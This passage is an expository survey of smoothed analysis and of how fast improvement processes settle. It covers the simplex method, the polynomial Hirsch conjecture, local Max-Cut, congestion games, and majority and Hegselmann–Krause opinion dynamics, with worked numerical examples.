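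Researchers select instances too, so benchmarks may misrepresent how easy practical problems are. The 2026 SAT Competition required each team to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten had to take an older solver, MiniSat, more than a minute but be easy enough for the team's own solver to finish within an hour. *GraphBench* similarly left out ranges of cryptographic formulas in which every formula either took a leading solver less than one second or remained unsolved after 5,000 seconds. Removing trivial formulas makes practical problems look harder than they are, while removing those too hard to solve has the opposite effect. Benchmarks also omit problems that engineers never tried to write as formulas because they expected solvers to fail.

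Cryptography favors hard instances because designers discard any cipher they can break. The ciphers in use have therefore resisted every known attack, though designers cannot screen for attacks they don't know about. Buss (2018), in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, notes that solvers almost routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, but expects that no feasible search will solve formulas that encode the inversion of a hard one-way function.

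## Smoothed analysis, from linear programming to best-response dynamics

In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks the instance, and random noise then shifts each number in it slightly. If an algorithm is slow only when the numbers are related in a very precise way, the noise disrupts that relationship and the algorithm usually finishes quickly.

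Suppose an instance x consists of N numbers between −1 and 1. Let T(x) be the algorithm's running time on x, and let g be a list of N independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothed complexity at noise level σ is

max_x E[T(x + σg)],

where E is the average over the noise. With σ = 0 this is the worst-case running time. If σ is so large that the noise drowns out x, it is an average-case running time. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this quantity grows no faster than a polynomial in N and 1/σ. Some theorems use a more general model, in which the adversary chooses a separate distribution for each number, subject to a cap φ on its probability density. Uniform noise of up to ±0.01 has density 50, so a large φ allows very little noise.

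Averaging over a small neighborhood is a stricter test than averaging over all instances. Suppose an algorithm takes 50 numbers between −1 and 1 and is slow whenever all of them lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A uniformly random instance is slow with probability 10^−50, so the average-case running time hardly changes. But if an adversary sets every number to 0.5, the instance stays slow under any noise of up to ±0.1. A good smoothed bound rules out slow regions like this one, though isolated slow instances may remain. If the expected time over the perturbations is a million steps, at most one perturbed instance in a thousand can take more than a billion.

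### The simplex method

A linear program is the problem of choosing values for d variables to maximize a weighted sum of them, subject to n linear inequalities. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make with limited labor and materials. The allowed points form a polyhedron, and if an optimum exists, there is usually one at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better corner. When several edges increase the sum, a pivot rule determines which one to follow.

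Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that this walk can take exponentially long. In a three-dimensional version of their example, the goal is to maximize z subject to

0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  0.1x ≤ y ≤ 1 − 0.1x,  0.1y ≤ z ≤ 1 − 0.1y.

These inequalities describe a slightly squashed cube. One edge leads straight from the corner (0, 0, 0) to the best corner, (0, 0, 1). But a rule that always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight corners, and z rises as follows:

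0 → 0.01 → 0.09 → 0.1 → 0.9 → 0.91 → 0.99 → 1

With d variables, the same route takes 2^d − 1 steps, or about 10^15 for d = 50. Klee and Minty scaled their cubes so that Dantzig's rule also visits every corner. Researchers have since found examples requiring a superpolynomial number of steps for essentially every well-studied pivot rule.

The long route depends on tiny differences between corners. With 50 variables, the first step raises the objective by only 10^−49. If noise gives the first variable a weight of a millionth in the objective, positive or negative, the noise alone determines whether that step raises or lowers the objective.

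Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity with one pivot rule, which projects the polyhedron onto a plane and follows the outline of its shadow. Later versions of the proof show that noise keeps the outline's edges from being very short on average, so an outline of limited length can't have too many edges. The original bound on the number of steps grew like σ^−30 · d^55 · n^86. For 10 variables, 100 inequalities and σ = 0.01, that is about 10^287, but such a polyhedron has fewer than 2 × 10^13 corners, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this size. It was important because it showed that the growth was polynomial.

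The bounds have improved greatly. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2025), Huiberts, Lee and Zhang reduced the dependence on noise to σ^−3/2. Also in 2025, Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts reached σ^−1/2 · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4). In the example above, their bound is about 80,000 steps if the hidden constant is 1. Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies their bound by 10 and the σ^−3/2 bound by 1,000.

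Bach and Huiberts also proved that the exponent −1/2 is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. On some polyhedra, even after smoothing, the shortest route along edges between some pair of corners takes at least about σ^−1/2 · √d steps, so no pivot rule can take fewer steps between them. These polyhedra need about (4/σ)^d inequalities, which is 10^26 for 10 variables and σ = 0.01, so the lower bound is not a practical concern.

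### The Hirsch conjecture and strongly polynomial algorithms

On the Klee–Minty cube, a bad rule takes a long route even though a short one exists. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that a short route always exists, with at most n − d edges between any two corners, where n is the number of facets and d is the dimension. A three-dimensional cube has six facets (its square faces), so the limit is three edges, the distance between opposite corners. *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (Santos, 2010) presents a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) with 43 dimensions and 86 facets that breaks the limit. The known violations were small, though, and a polynomial in n and d might still have bounded the length of the shortest route. This weaker claim became known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

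OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24, 2026, with a proof in Lean. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some shortest routes between corners of the counterexample polytopes grow faster than any fixed power of n. This remains true even if a single step can jump between any two corners of the same s-dimensional face, as long as s grows more slowly than every fixed power of n. Therefore, no pivot rule can make the simplex method polynomial in the worst case if the method visits only exact corners.

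The practical effect is slight. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), according to an AI model's calculation reported by Huiberts. Real solvers also don't confine themselves to exact corners.

OpenAI released a second result the same day, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan had shown in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations in Khachiyan's method grows with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, that number depends only on the numbers of variables and inequalities. So a walk from corner to corner can take superpolynomially long to reach an answer that another method computes quickly. Anyone predicting a system of agents likewise has to distinguish the time the agents take to reach an outcome from the time an outsider needs to calculate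 it, because the agents may take much longer.

### Does the noise resemble real data?

Gaussian noise changes every number in a linear program, including the zeros. A delivery schedule might have 10,000 variables and 10,000 inequalities, with only five variables in each inequality, and so 50,000 nonzero coefficients. Noise raises this to 100 million, so that each truck's capacity depends slightly on the cargo of every other truck. Many of the original numbers are also exact because they come from rules, such as one driver per truck, rather than measurements. A theorem about noisy polyhedra doesn't cover such a program, even if the simplex method solves it quickly.

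In 2025 Huiberts and coauthors proposed an alternative called "by the book" analysis, which models the solver as well as its data. Solvers rescale their inputs and accept answers that violate constraints by a tiny tolerance. They also deliberately shift some bounds or costs slightly. Under assumptions based on these practices, Huiberts and coauthors proved that a simplex method runs in polynomial time. The randomness comes from the software, so the proof doesn't need to assume that the data are random. Huiberts points out that the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture implies that shifting the bounds provably speeds up the simplex method.

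### Contrarian agents and their potential function

Best-response dynamics, in which agents take turns switching to their best option, resembles the simplex method. In the earlier Max-Cut example, each contrarian agent's payoff is the total weight of its links to neighbors with the other opinion, and the cut is the total weight of all links between agents who disagree. When an agent switches to improve its payoff, only its own links are affected, so the cut rises by exactly as much as the payoff does. The cut is therefore a potential function, a single number that every improving switch raises, so the switching must eventually stop.

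Finding a resting state is called local Max-Cut, and switching one agent at a time is called FLIP. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, note that a resting state is the same as a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which no player randomizes) of a "party affiliation game". Local Max-Cut is also closely related to finding a stable state of a Hopfield neural network.

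For example, let three agents all start with A. The link between agents 1 and 2 has weight 1, the link between 1 and 3 has weight 2, and the link between 2 and 3 has weight 4. Depending on who moves first, the following can happen:

| Who switches, in order | Cut after each switch | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | A, A, B |
| 1, 2 | 3, 6 | B, B, A |
| 1, 3, 1 | 3, 5, 6 | A, A, B |

The process can take one, two or three switches. The final share of A can be a third or two-thirds, so a forecaster who knows every weight and every starting opinion still needs to know the order of moves.

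With whole-number weights, each switch raises the cut by at least 1. In a network of 1,000 agents with positive weights of at most 100, the weights total at most about 50 million, so the network settles within that many switches. The exponentially long paths mentioned earlier need weights with many digits. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* describes networks on which FLIP can take at least 2^(cn) switches for some constant c > 0, whatever rule picks the next agent. Such networks exist even when no agent has more than four neighbors, but if no agent has more than three, FLIP always finishes in polynomial time.

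The PLS-completeness of local Max-Cut is a separate obstacle that concerns every method of finding a resting state, not only FLIP. It implies hardness only under an unproved conjecture, whereas the existence of exponentially long paths has been proved. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, 2024) mentions local search problems that have exponentially long paths but can be solved efficiently by centralized methods such as linear programming.

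### Why noise shortens the paths

Suppose each link weight is drawn independently from a distribution on [−1, 1] with density at most φ. The cut's total weight can rise by at most the number of links, so if every switch gains more than ε, FLIP makes at most (number of links)/ε switches. The hard part is showing that tiny gains are rare.

This is easy when agents have few neighbors. An agent's gain is the sum of its link weights, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on whether the neighbor on that link currently agrees with it. With all but one of these weights fixed, the gain lies between 0 and ε only if the remaining weight falls in a particular interval of length ε, which happens with probability at most φε. An agent with Δ neighbors has 2^Δ possible patterns of agreement, so the network has n · 2^Δ possible gains.

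With 1,000 agents, ten neighbors each, φ = 50 and ε = 2 × 10^−10, there are 1,024,000 possible gains, and the probability that any of them lies between 0 and ε is about 1%. The network has 5,000 links, so in at least 99% of cases FLIP stops within 2.5 × 10^13 switches, whatever the starting state and the order of switches. That is still a large number, but it is far smaller than 2^1000. Giannakopoulos and colleagues proved a similar bound on the expected number of switches, proportional to 2^Δ times the number of agents times the square of the number of links. Raising the number of neighbors from 10 to 30 multiplies this bound by about nine million.

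If every agent is a neighbor of every other, each faces 2^999 patterns, and some of the possible gains are almost certainly tiny. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin solved this problem by considering blocks of consecutive switches. A single tiny gain may well happen, but a long block in which every gain is tiny is very unlikely. As Chen and colleagues outline it, the proof works roughly as follows:

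1. If a block of switches raises the cut by at most ε, then every switch in it gains at most ε.
2. When an agent switches twice within the block, add its two gains. The links to neighbors that stayed put in between cancel out. In the order 1, 3, 1 above, agent 1 first gains w₁₂ + w₁₃ and later gains w₁₃ − w₁₂. The sum is 2w₁₃, and agent 2 has dropped out of it. The proof can therefore ignore the opinions of agents that don't move during the block.
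3. Let r be the number of these sums that are linearly independent, so that none is a combination of the others. The probability that all r of them lie between 0 and 2ε is at most (2φε)^r.
4. Every run of 5n switches contains a block of some length ℓ for which r is at least a constant times ℓ/log n.
5. There are at most n^ℓ possible blocks of length ℓ, and at most 2^ℓ starting opinions for the agents that move in each. When ε is about 1/(φ · n^(C log n)) for a suitable constant C, even the chance that at least one of them has only tiny gains is close to zero.

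So, with probability close to one, every run of 5n switches raises the cut by more than ε. The cut can rise by at most about n² in total, so FLIP stops within φ · n^(O(log n)) switches, where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n. This growth is called quasi-polynomial, meaning that it eventually exceeds every polynomial but is far slower than exponential.

Chen and colleagues showed with an example that the loss of a factor of log n in step 4 is unavoidable for consecutive switches. They reduced the loss to √(log n) by picking switches that need not be consecutive, while keeping the sums in step 2 the same.

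### Bounds for different networks

*Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (Elsässer and Tscheuschner, 2010) had already given a polynomial bound for networks where each agent has at most about log n neighbors. *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (Angel, Bubeck and colleagues, 2016) gave one for complete networks, where everyone is linked to everyone else. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran, 2018) then roughly halved the exponent in that bound.

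| Result | Networks | Switches, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Elsässer and Tscheuschner | At most about log n neighbors each | Polynomial |
| Etscheid and Röglin | All | φ · n^(O(log n)) |
| Angel and colleagues | Complete | φ^5 · n^15.1 |
| Bibak and colleagues | Complete | φ · n^7.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | All | φ · n^(O(√log n)) |

In *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (2023), Schwartzman extended the polynomial bounds to networks with low arboricity, which is the smallest number of loop-free networks needed to cover all the links. If one hub has 999 neighbors and there are no other links, the arboricity is only 1. The bound is polynomial if the arboricity grows slightly more slowly than log n.

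Schwartzman called proving a polynomial bound for all networks a major open problem, and it appears to have remained open in early December 2026. The October 2026 selection of theory results from the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes nothing on local Max-Cut. At realistic sizes, the difference between polynomial and quasi-polynomial bounds may not matter much. For 1,000 agents, the polynomial n^7.83 is about 3 × 10^23, while the quasi-polynomial n^(√log n) would be only about three billion if the hidden constant in the best general bound were 1 and the logarithm were base 2.

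The results for complete networks share a weakness with the smoothed analysis of linear programs. Applying these results to a network with missing links requires noise that makes every unlinked pair of nodes influence each other slightly. The bounds of Etscheid and Röglin, Chen and colleagues, and Schwartzman require noise only on existing links.

A forecaster also has to ask where the noise comes from. *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games* (Loff and Skomra, 2024) gives the usual justification for smoothed analysis, that real-world data contain small random perturbations. This makes sense for an engineer, because the solver receives the noisy program. But suppose a forecaster measures the link weights in a network with small random errors. The forecaster's model will probably settle quickly, but the agents may not, because they respond to the true weights,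 which may contain no noise.

### Congestion and coordination games

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose three drivers can choose between two roads. The first road takes 10k minutes when k drivers use it, and the second takes 15k. If all three take the first road, each needs 30 minutes, and one of them can cut this to 15 by moving to the second.

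*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the potential function that Robert Rosenthal found for these games in 1973. It adds up the delays each road would have with one driver, two drivers, and so on up to its current number, then sums these totals over all roads. In the example, the move lowers the potential from 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 to 10 + 20 + 15 = 45, which matches the driver's saving of 15 minutes. The other two drivers now need 20 minutes each and would need 30 on the second road, so they stay.

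Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete in general. Giannakopoulos and colleagues added independent noise to the delays and proved that players who switch one at a time to better strategies reach an equilibrium in polynomially many steps on average, provided that each switch affects at most a fixed number of resources. Without noise, finding an equilibrium is still PLS-hard under this restriction. The condition might suit a firm that replaces one supplier at a time, but a driver who takes a different route across a city can swap hundreds of road segments. For routing games, they prove polynomial bounds only on certain classes of networks.

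Network coordination games generalize local Max-Cut. Each link is a two-player game in which each player has k options and both receive the same payoff, so the total payoff over all links is a potential function. Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018), in *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, proved that for constant k and noisy payoffs, the number of improving moves is polynomial on complete networks and quasi-polynomial on all others. Giannakopoulos and colleagues later proved polynomial bounds for sparse networks in which each player has either a constant number of neighbors and any number of options, or at most about log n neighbors and a constant number of options.

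These models apply the noise to the payoff that the two players share. If the noise affected each player's payoff separately, the game might no longer have a potential function. Suppose two players would each gain 0.01 by matching, and the noise turns this into a loss of 0.01 for one of them. That player now wants to differ while the other still wants to match, so they take turns switching forever.

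Randomness can also come from errors in the players' actions, and these errors can lengthen the path to equilibrium as well as shorten it. A Nash equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it survives when every player has a tiny chance of choosing any action by mistake. Anagnostides and colleagues found potential games in which best responses reach some Nash equilibrium in polynomially many steps but need exponentially many to reach a trembling-hand perfect one. They also found games where the reverse holds.

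### Where noise does not help

Some improvement processes stay slow after smoothing. In one, up to three contrarian agents may switch together whenever this raises the cut. In *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut*, Lukas Michel and Alex Scott constructed networks on which this process can take 2^(c√n) moves for some constant c > 0, even with random noise in the weights.

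Howard's policy iteration, a method for planning when the results of actions are partly random, can also be slow. A plan names one action for each of n states. In each round, the method finds every state where a different action would do better under the current plan, and switches all of these states to their best actions at once. Loff and Skomra report a theorem by Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis, who found problems on which this takes at least 2^(n^c) rounds, up to a constant in the exponent. The bound still holds if each payoff changes by any amount up to ±1/p(n), for some polynomial p, so the slow instances fill a neighborhood, like the box around 0.5 in the earlier example. Linear programming, however, solves these one-person problems in polynomial time.

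Loff and Skomra studied games without chance moves, in which two opponents take turns and each action leads to a definite next state. They proved that a slightly different version of policy iteration solves these games in polynomial time when the payoffs are noisy. At the time, nobody knew a polynomial algorithm for the worst case. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI has since found one, which also covers games with chance moves.

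In 2006 Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in general two-player games remains hard under smoothing with noise of size 1/p(n), where n is the number of strategies and p is a suitable polynomial. If a fast algorithm could solve noisy games, we could take any game, add noise to the payoffs ourselves, and run the algorithm. Its answer would be an approximate equilibrium of the original game. For example, if the noise changed each payoff by at most 0.001, neither player could gain more than 0.002 in the original game by deviating. But finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-hard when the allowed error is 1/p(n), so solving games with correspondingly small noise must be hard too.

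The same trick fails for local Max-Cut because approximate resting states are easy to find. If agents switch only when they gain at least ε, they stop after at most n²/ε switches. Boodaghians and colleagues offer this as the intuition for why noise helps in games with a potential function. In those games, progress is slow only when gains are tiny, and noise makes long runs of tiny gains unlikely. General games have no potential function to measure progress.

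Larger noise does not make equilibria easy to find either. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can find equilibria to any constant precision, so the argument of Chen, Deng and Teng doesn't work for noise of constant size. In 2020 Boodaghians and coauthors proved PPAD-hardness for constant noise with a different argument that uses randomized reductions. By contrast, Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed in 2007 that a game with entirely random payoffs almost always has an equilibrium in which each player randomizes between just two strategies. With 100 strategies each, a computer needs to check only about 25 million combinations of strategy pairs. Finding a two-player equilibrium is thus easy on average under uniformly random payoffs but hard in the smoothed sense, if PPAD is hard for randomized algorithms.

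### Zero-sum games and fixed points

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Simpler methods, in which both players gradually adjust their strategies, can be much slower. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) illustrates one reason with a game in which each player has three strategies. If both choose strategy 1, the row player pays the column player γ. If both choose 2, the payment is 2γ, and if both choose 3, it is 1. If their choices differ, neither player pays.

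Let γ be one millionth. In equilibrium, each player uses strategy 1 about two-thirds of the time, strategy 2 about one-third, and strategy 3 less than once in a million rounds. Now suppose the row player always chooses 1 and the column player always chooses 3. The row player can't improve, and the column player could gain only a millionth by switching, even though the column player's behavior is far from equilibrium. A learning method may take a very long time to correct a mistake when the gain from correcting it is so small.

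Anagnostides and Sandholm proved that Gaussian noise in the payoffs removes this problem with high probability. Three gradient-based methods then get within ε of equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and 1/σ, multiplied by log(1/ε). Each extra digit of precision therefore takes a fixed number of additional steps. Strategies with near-equilibrium payoffs are also close to equilibrium themselves, up to a polynomial factor. But plain gradient descent and ascent may never converge, and the bound they obtained for a fourth method, optimistic multiplicative weights, is still not polynomial.

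For games that are not zero-sum, the positive results reduce running times, but they remain exponential. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the related problem of finding a fixed point of a continuous map F, which is a point x where F(x) = x. The standard approach covers an n-dimensional ball with cells of width about ε and checks them all, which takes (1/ε)^(O(n)) steps in the worst case.

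Their algorithm begins with large cells. It discards any cell in which F moves the center too far for the cell to contain a fixed point, then divides the remaining cells into smaller ones and repeats. If noise keeps the values of F from concentrating anywhere, the algorithm keeps a cell of width r with probability at most about (Cr)^n, for some constant C. There are about (C/r)^n such cells, so the expected number it keeps is at most about C^(2n), no matter how small r is. The search therefore takes 2^(O(n)) · log(1/ε) steps. In three dimensions with ε = 10^−6, and all hidden constants equal to 1, this is 160 steps instead of 10^18.

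Attias and colleagues also derived a lower bound of 2^(cn) evaluations of F for some constant c > 0, even with noise, so the factor exponential in n can't be avoided. They applied the same search to Nash equilibria in games with a fixed number of players and n strategies each, where every action has a small random cost. The improvement is smaller there, because even in the worst case an earlier algorithm already took only 2^(O(n)) steps times a polynomial in the number of digits of precision.

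## How fast networks of interacting agents settle

When agents take turns improving a shared potential, they must eventually stop. This guarantee fails when agents follow weighted majorities and all update at once, since two neighbors may swap opinions forever. In the early 1980s Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos found a different quantity that keeps falling in this case, computed from the network's states at two consecutive steps.

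Kaaser, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale (2015), in *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process*, describe it for equal weights using "bad arrows". Replace each link with two arrows, one in each direction, and think of the arrow from v to u as advice from v to adopt its current opinion. The arrow is bad at step t if u holds the other opinion at step t + 1. An agent with an even number of neighbors also gets an arrow to itself, which breaks ties in favor of its current opinion and never overrides a real majority. The proof then goes as follows:

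1. The bad arrows into u at step t come from neighbors whose opinions at step t differ from u's opinion at step t + 1.
2. The bad arrows out of u at step t − 1 lead to neighbors whose opinions at step t differ from u's opinion at step t − 1.
3. Both counts compare u with the same neighbors at the same moment. Since u adopts their majority opinion at step t + 1, the first count can't exceed the second, and it is smaller if u's opinions at steps t − 1 and t + 1 differ.
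4. Every arrow leads out of one agent and into one agent. Summing over all agents, the number of bad arrows therefore falls at every step until the whole network matches its state two steps earlier.

With unequal weights, the same argument works if we add up the weights of the bad arrows. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) gives an English version of Goles and Olivos's original French proof, which also allows negative weights and a different threshold for each agent. The proof requires mutual influence because it replaces an arrow into u with the arrow out of u on the same link.

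The argument also limits the settling time. Each agent starts by following a majority, so at most half of the arrows into it are bad at first. Kaaser and colleagues conclude that a network with equal weights settles within 1 + |E| − |V_odd|/2 steps, where |E| is the number of links and |V_odd| is the number of agents with an odd number of neighbors. A line of agents can come within one step of this bound. If opinions alternate along the line except that the last two agents agree, those two keep their opinions while the others keep flipping, and one more agent stops flipping at each step.

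For 1,000 agents who are all neighbors of one another, the bound is 499,001 steps. Such a network needs at most one step, because any majority wins immediately, and if the agents are evenly split, the two halves swap sides at every step.

### Slow networks with equal weights

In 2013 Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer proved in *Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks* that some networks take at least about n²/(log n)² steps to settle, which is almost n². Most people who had worked on the problem seem to have expected the longest settling time to grow only in proportion to n.

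In a simple version of the construction, k² agents stand in a line, and a change of opinion travels along it one agent at a time. When the change reaches the end, it triggers one of k "transistors", groups of 2k + 3 agents that send the opposite opinion down the line. Changes travel down the line k times, which takes about k³ steps, but the whole network has only a fixed multiple of k² agents. The settling time therefore grows as n^1.5, where n is the number of agents. Adding layers of transistors that restart the network raises this to nearly n². In the largest simulated network, 5,518 agents took 45,985 steps to settle, or about eight steps per agent.

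A forecaster could simulate all 45,985 steps in seconds, so slow settling at this scale doesn't prevent prediction. A guarantee that covers every possible starting state is much harder to give. Kaaser and colleagues proved that deciding whether some set of starting opinions takes at least k steps to settle is NP-complete, even with equal weights.

### Large weights and one-way influence

Unequal weights can make the transient exponentially long. In *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating*, Goles and Martinez (1989) began with two agents that pass through all four of their joint states before stopping, then added agents three at a time. One of the new agents switches on when the old network finishes, and the other two reset it so that it runs again. Each addition therefore slightly more than doubles the transient. With 32 agents it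 lasts 6,141 steps, and with 302 agents about 8 × 10^30.

This construction uses some negative weights, but *Stabilization Time in Weighted Minority Processes* (2019) describes earlier work in which a weighted majority process also takes exponentially long. In both cases the weights must differ enormously in size. If all weights are whole numbers, the total weight of the bad arrows falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, so the 302-agent network needs some weights with more than 20 digits. By the same reasoning, 1,000 agents with positive ten-bit weights must settle within about a billion steps. Goles and Martinez remark that exponentially long settling times are rare in numerical experiments, where networks with mutual weights usually settle in a number of steps proportional to n.

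When influence runs one way, the final cycle can be long too. For example, 100 agents can be arranged in nine rings of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 agents, with each agent copying the one behind it. If every ring starts with a single A, the network first returns to its starting state after 223,092,870 steps. But a long cycle is not evidence of hardness. This network's state at step T is trivial to predict, because the remainder when T is divided by a ring's length gives the position of that ring's A.

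One-way networks can also be hard to predict. In *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete*, Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2019) proved that deciding whether a network ever reaches a fixed state is PSPACE-complete, even under the plain majority rule with equal weights and at most six influences on each agent. They had to build a computer out of agents who only imitate, and imitation can't turn a "yes" into a "no", so they encoded each bit as a pair of agents who disagree, with (A, B) for true and (B, A) for false. Crossing the connections then turns true into false and false into true.

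The network uses these pairs to run a program with limited memory. It also contains an "alarm", an evenly split group of agents who all flip at every step, so the network can't reach a fixed state while the alarm is active. The two halves of the alarm cancel out each other's influence on the rest of the network. If the program halts, the two agents in some pair come to agree, and a chain of agents passes this change on to the alarm. The alarm then becomes unanimous and pulls everyone else into agreement. The network therefore settles if and only if the program halts, which may take exponentially many steps.

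One-way influence is common in real networks, where most of a celebrity's followers have no influence on the celebrity. But the proof also relies on carefully arranged circuits and starting opinions. If the one-way links never form a loop, the network settles in at most as many steps as there are links in its longest chain. Chistikov and colleagues left open how hard the question is for random networks.

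### Majority opinion on random networks

Much more is known about random networks with mutual links. Suppose each pair of n agents is linked with probability p, so that an agent has about d = pn neighbors, and each agent's starting opinion is set by a coin toss. Itai Benjamini and colleagues proved that if d is at least a large enough multiple of √n, everyone holds the same opinion after four steps with probability at least 0.4. They conjectured that the true probability is close to one. *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics* (Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai, 2019) proves this and shows that the shared opinion is the one with more supporters at the start.

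A rough calculation by Benjamini and colleagues explains the speed. If a million agents start with opinions set by coin tosses, one opinion typically leads by about 1,000. Among an agent's 10,000 neighbors, the expected lead is then about ten, while chance moves the balance by about 100 either way. About 54% of agents therefore see a majority for the leading opinion, and after one step its lead is about 80,000. The expected lead in a typical neighborhood is now 800, far larger than the variation due to chance, so nearly everyone adopts the leading opinion at the next step. The calculation treats opinions as if they were randomly reshuffled among the agents at every step. Most of the work in the proof is showing that the result still holds with the real dependence between neighbors.

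A forecaster can be almost certain that the final share of A will be 0% or 100%. Predicting which one is much harder, even though the rule is simple, because the initial majority may be only 50.05%. A pollster who samples 10,000 agents knows no more than a single agent with 10,000 neighbors, and would name the winner only about 54% of the time. An even smaller lead can decide the outcome on denser networks. Linh Tran and Van Vu showed that when p is constant, a lead of some fixed number of agents is very likely to produce unanimity within four steps, however large the network.

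The lead grows by a factor of about √d per step, so it takes longer to reach everyone in sparser networks. Earlier proofs followed the random process for at most three days, counting the starting opinions as day 1, and couldn't handle values of d much below n^(1/3). Kim and Tran (2022), in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*, came close to that limit. Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, proved unanimity whenever d is at least n^ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Their theorem gives unanimity within ten steps if d is about n^(1/4), and within 22 if d is about n^(1/10). They tracked groups of agents with the same history of opinions and showed that the leading opinion gains ground in every group. Like the four-step theorem, this result is asymptotic.

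Benjamini and colleagues also conjectured that at least 99% of agents will end up agreeing if d grows with n, however slowly. The conjecture remains open when d grows more slowly than every power of n, for example like (log n)². Very sparse networks are unlikely to reach unanimity, because some agents have no neighbors and never change their opinion. With an average of five neighbors, about 6,700 of a million agents would have none.

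When the number of neighbors stays fixed, the agents may never all agree. Benjamini and colleagues showed that if every agent has exactly four randomly chosen neighbors and each starts with A with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the network almost certainly never becomes unanimous. Agents in a closed loop who all hold B never change their opinion, because at least two of each agent's four neighbors also hold B and an agent keeps its opinion in a tie. In this range of probabilities, a large network almost certainly contains such loops for both opinions.

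Real social networks also have communities, whose members mostly listen to one another. *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models* (Dumitriu, Juo and Wang, 2026) studies two such communities in a network that is redrawn at every step. Depending on the starting opinions, the opinion with the initial lead may take over within three steps or need a number of steps that grows like a power of n. If each community starts with its own opinion, its internal links help preserve the division. The four-step result is therefore a poor guide to networks in which most links stay inside communities.

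### Opinions on a continuous scale

Opinions can also be numbers, such as a preferred tax rate. In a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, every agent moves at each step to the average of all opinions within distance 1 of its own, including its own. Three agents at 0, 0.9 and 1.8 all reach 0.9 after two steps. A small change in one starting opinion can turn this consensus into a permanent split. If the third agent starts at 2.0 instead, it is too far from the others to interact with them, so it stays at 2.0 while they meet at 0.45.

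In the Hegselmann-Krause model, agents' opinions always stop changing within a number of steps polynomial in n, the number of agents. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved this for opinions with any number of dimensions in *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (2012). They also showed that for one-dimensional opinions, the longest settling time is between about n² and n³ steps. For 1,000 agents, that is between a million and a billion steps, up to constant factors. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) reports that the best upper bound in higher dimensions is Anders Martinsson's n⁴, and that the first bound, by Bernard Chazelle, was n^(O(n)).

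*On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2019) finds that agents who hear only their contacts in a fixed social network may never exactly reach their final opinions. For example, suppose three agents start at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle one hears both others, but the outer two hear only the middle one. The outer agents halve their distance from 0.5 at every step but never reach it. This hardly matters to a forecaster, since they are within a millionth of 0.5 after 20 steps. Hoefer, Berenbrink and Kaaser prove that if agents update one at a time, they converge on any social network, and the expected number of updates needed to get within a given tolerance of stability is polynomial.

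The Hegselmann–Krause model is what Chazelle calls a diffusive influence system. In these systems, each agent moves to a weighted average of the positions of the agents it listens to. The agents' current positions determine who listens to whom, through rules that can be complicated, and an agent may influence another without being influenced in return. Some of these systems can simulate any Turing machine, so parts of their long-run behavior are undecidable.

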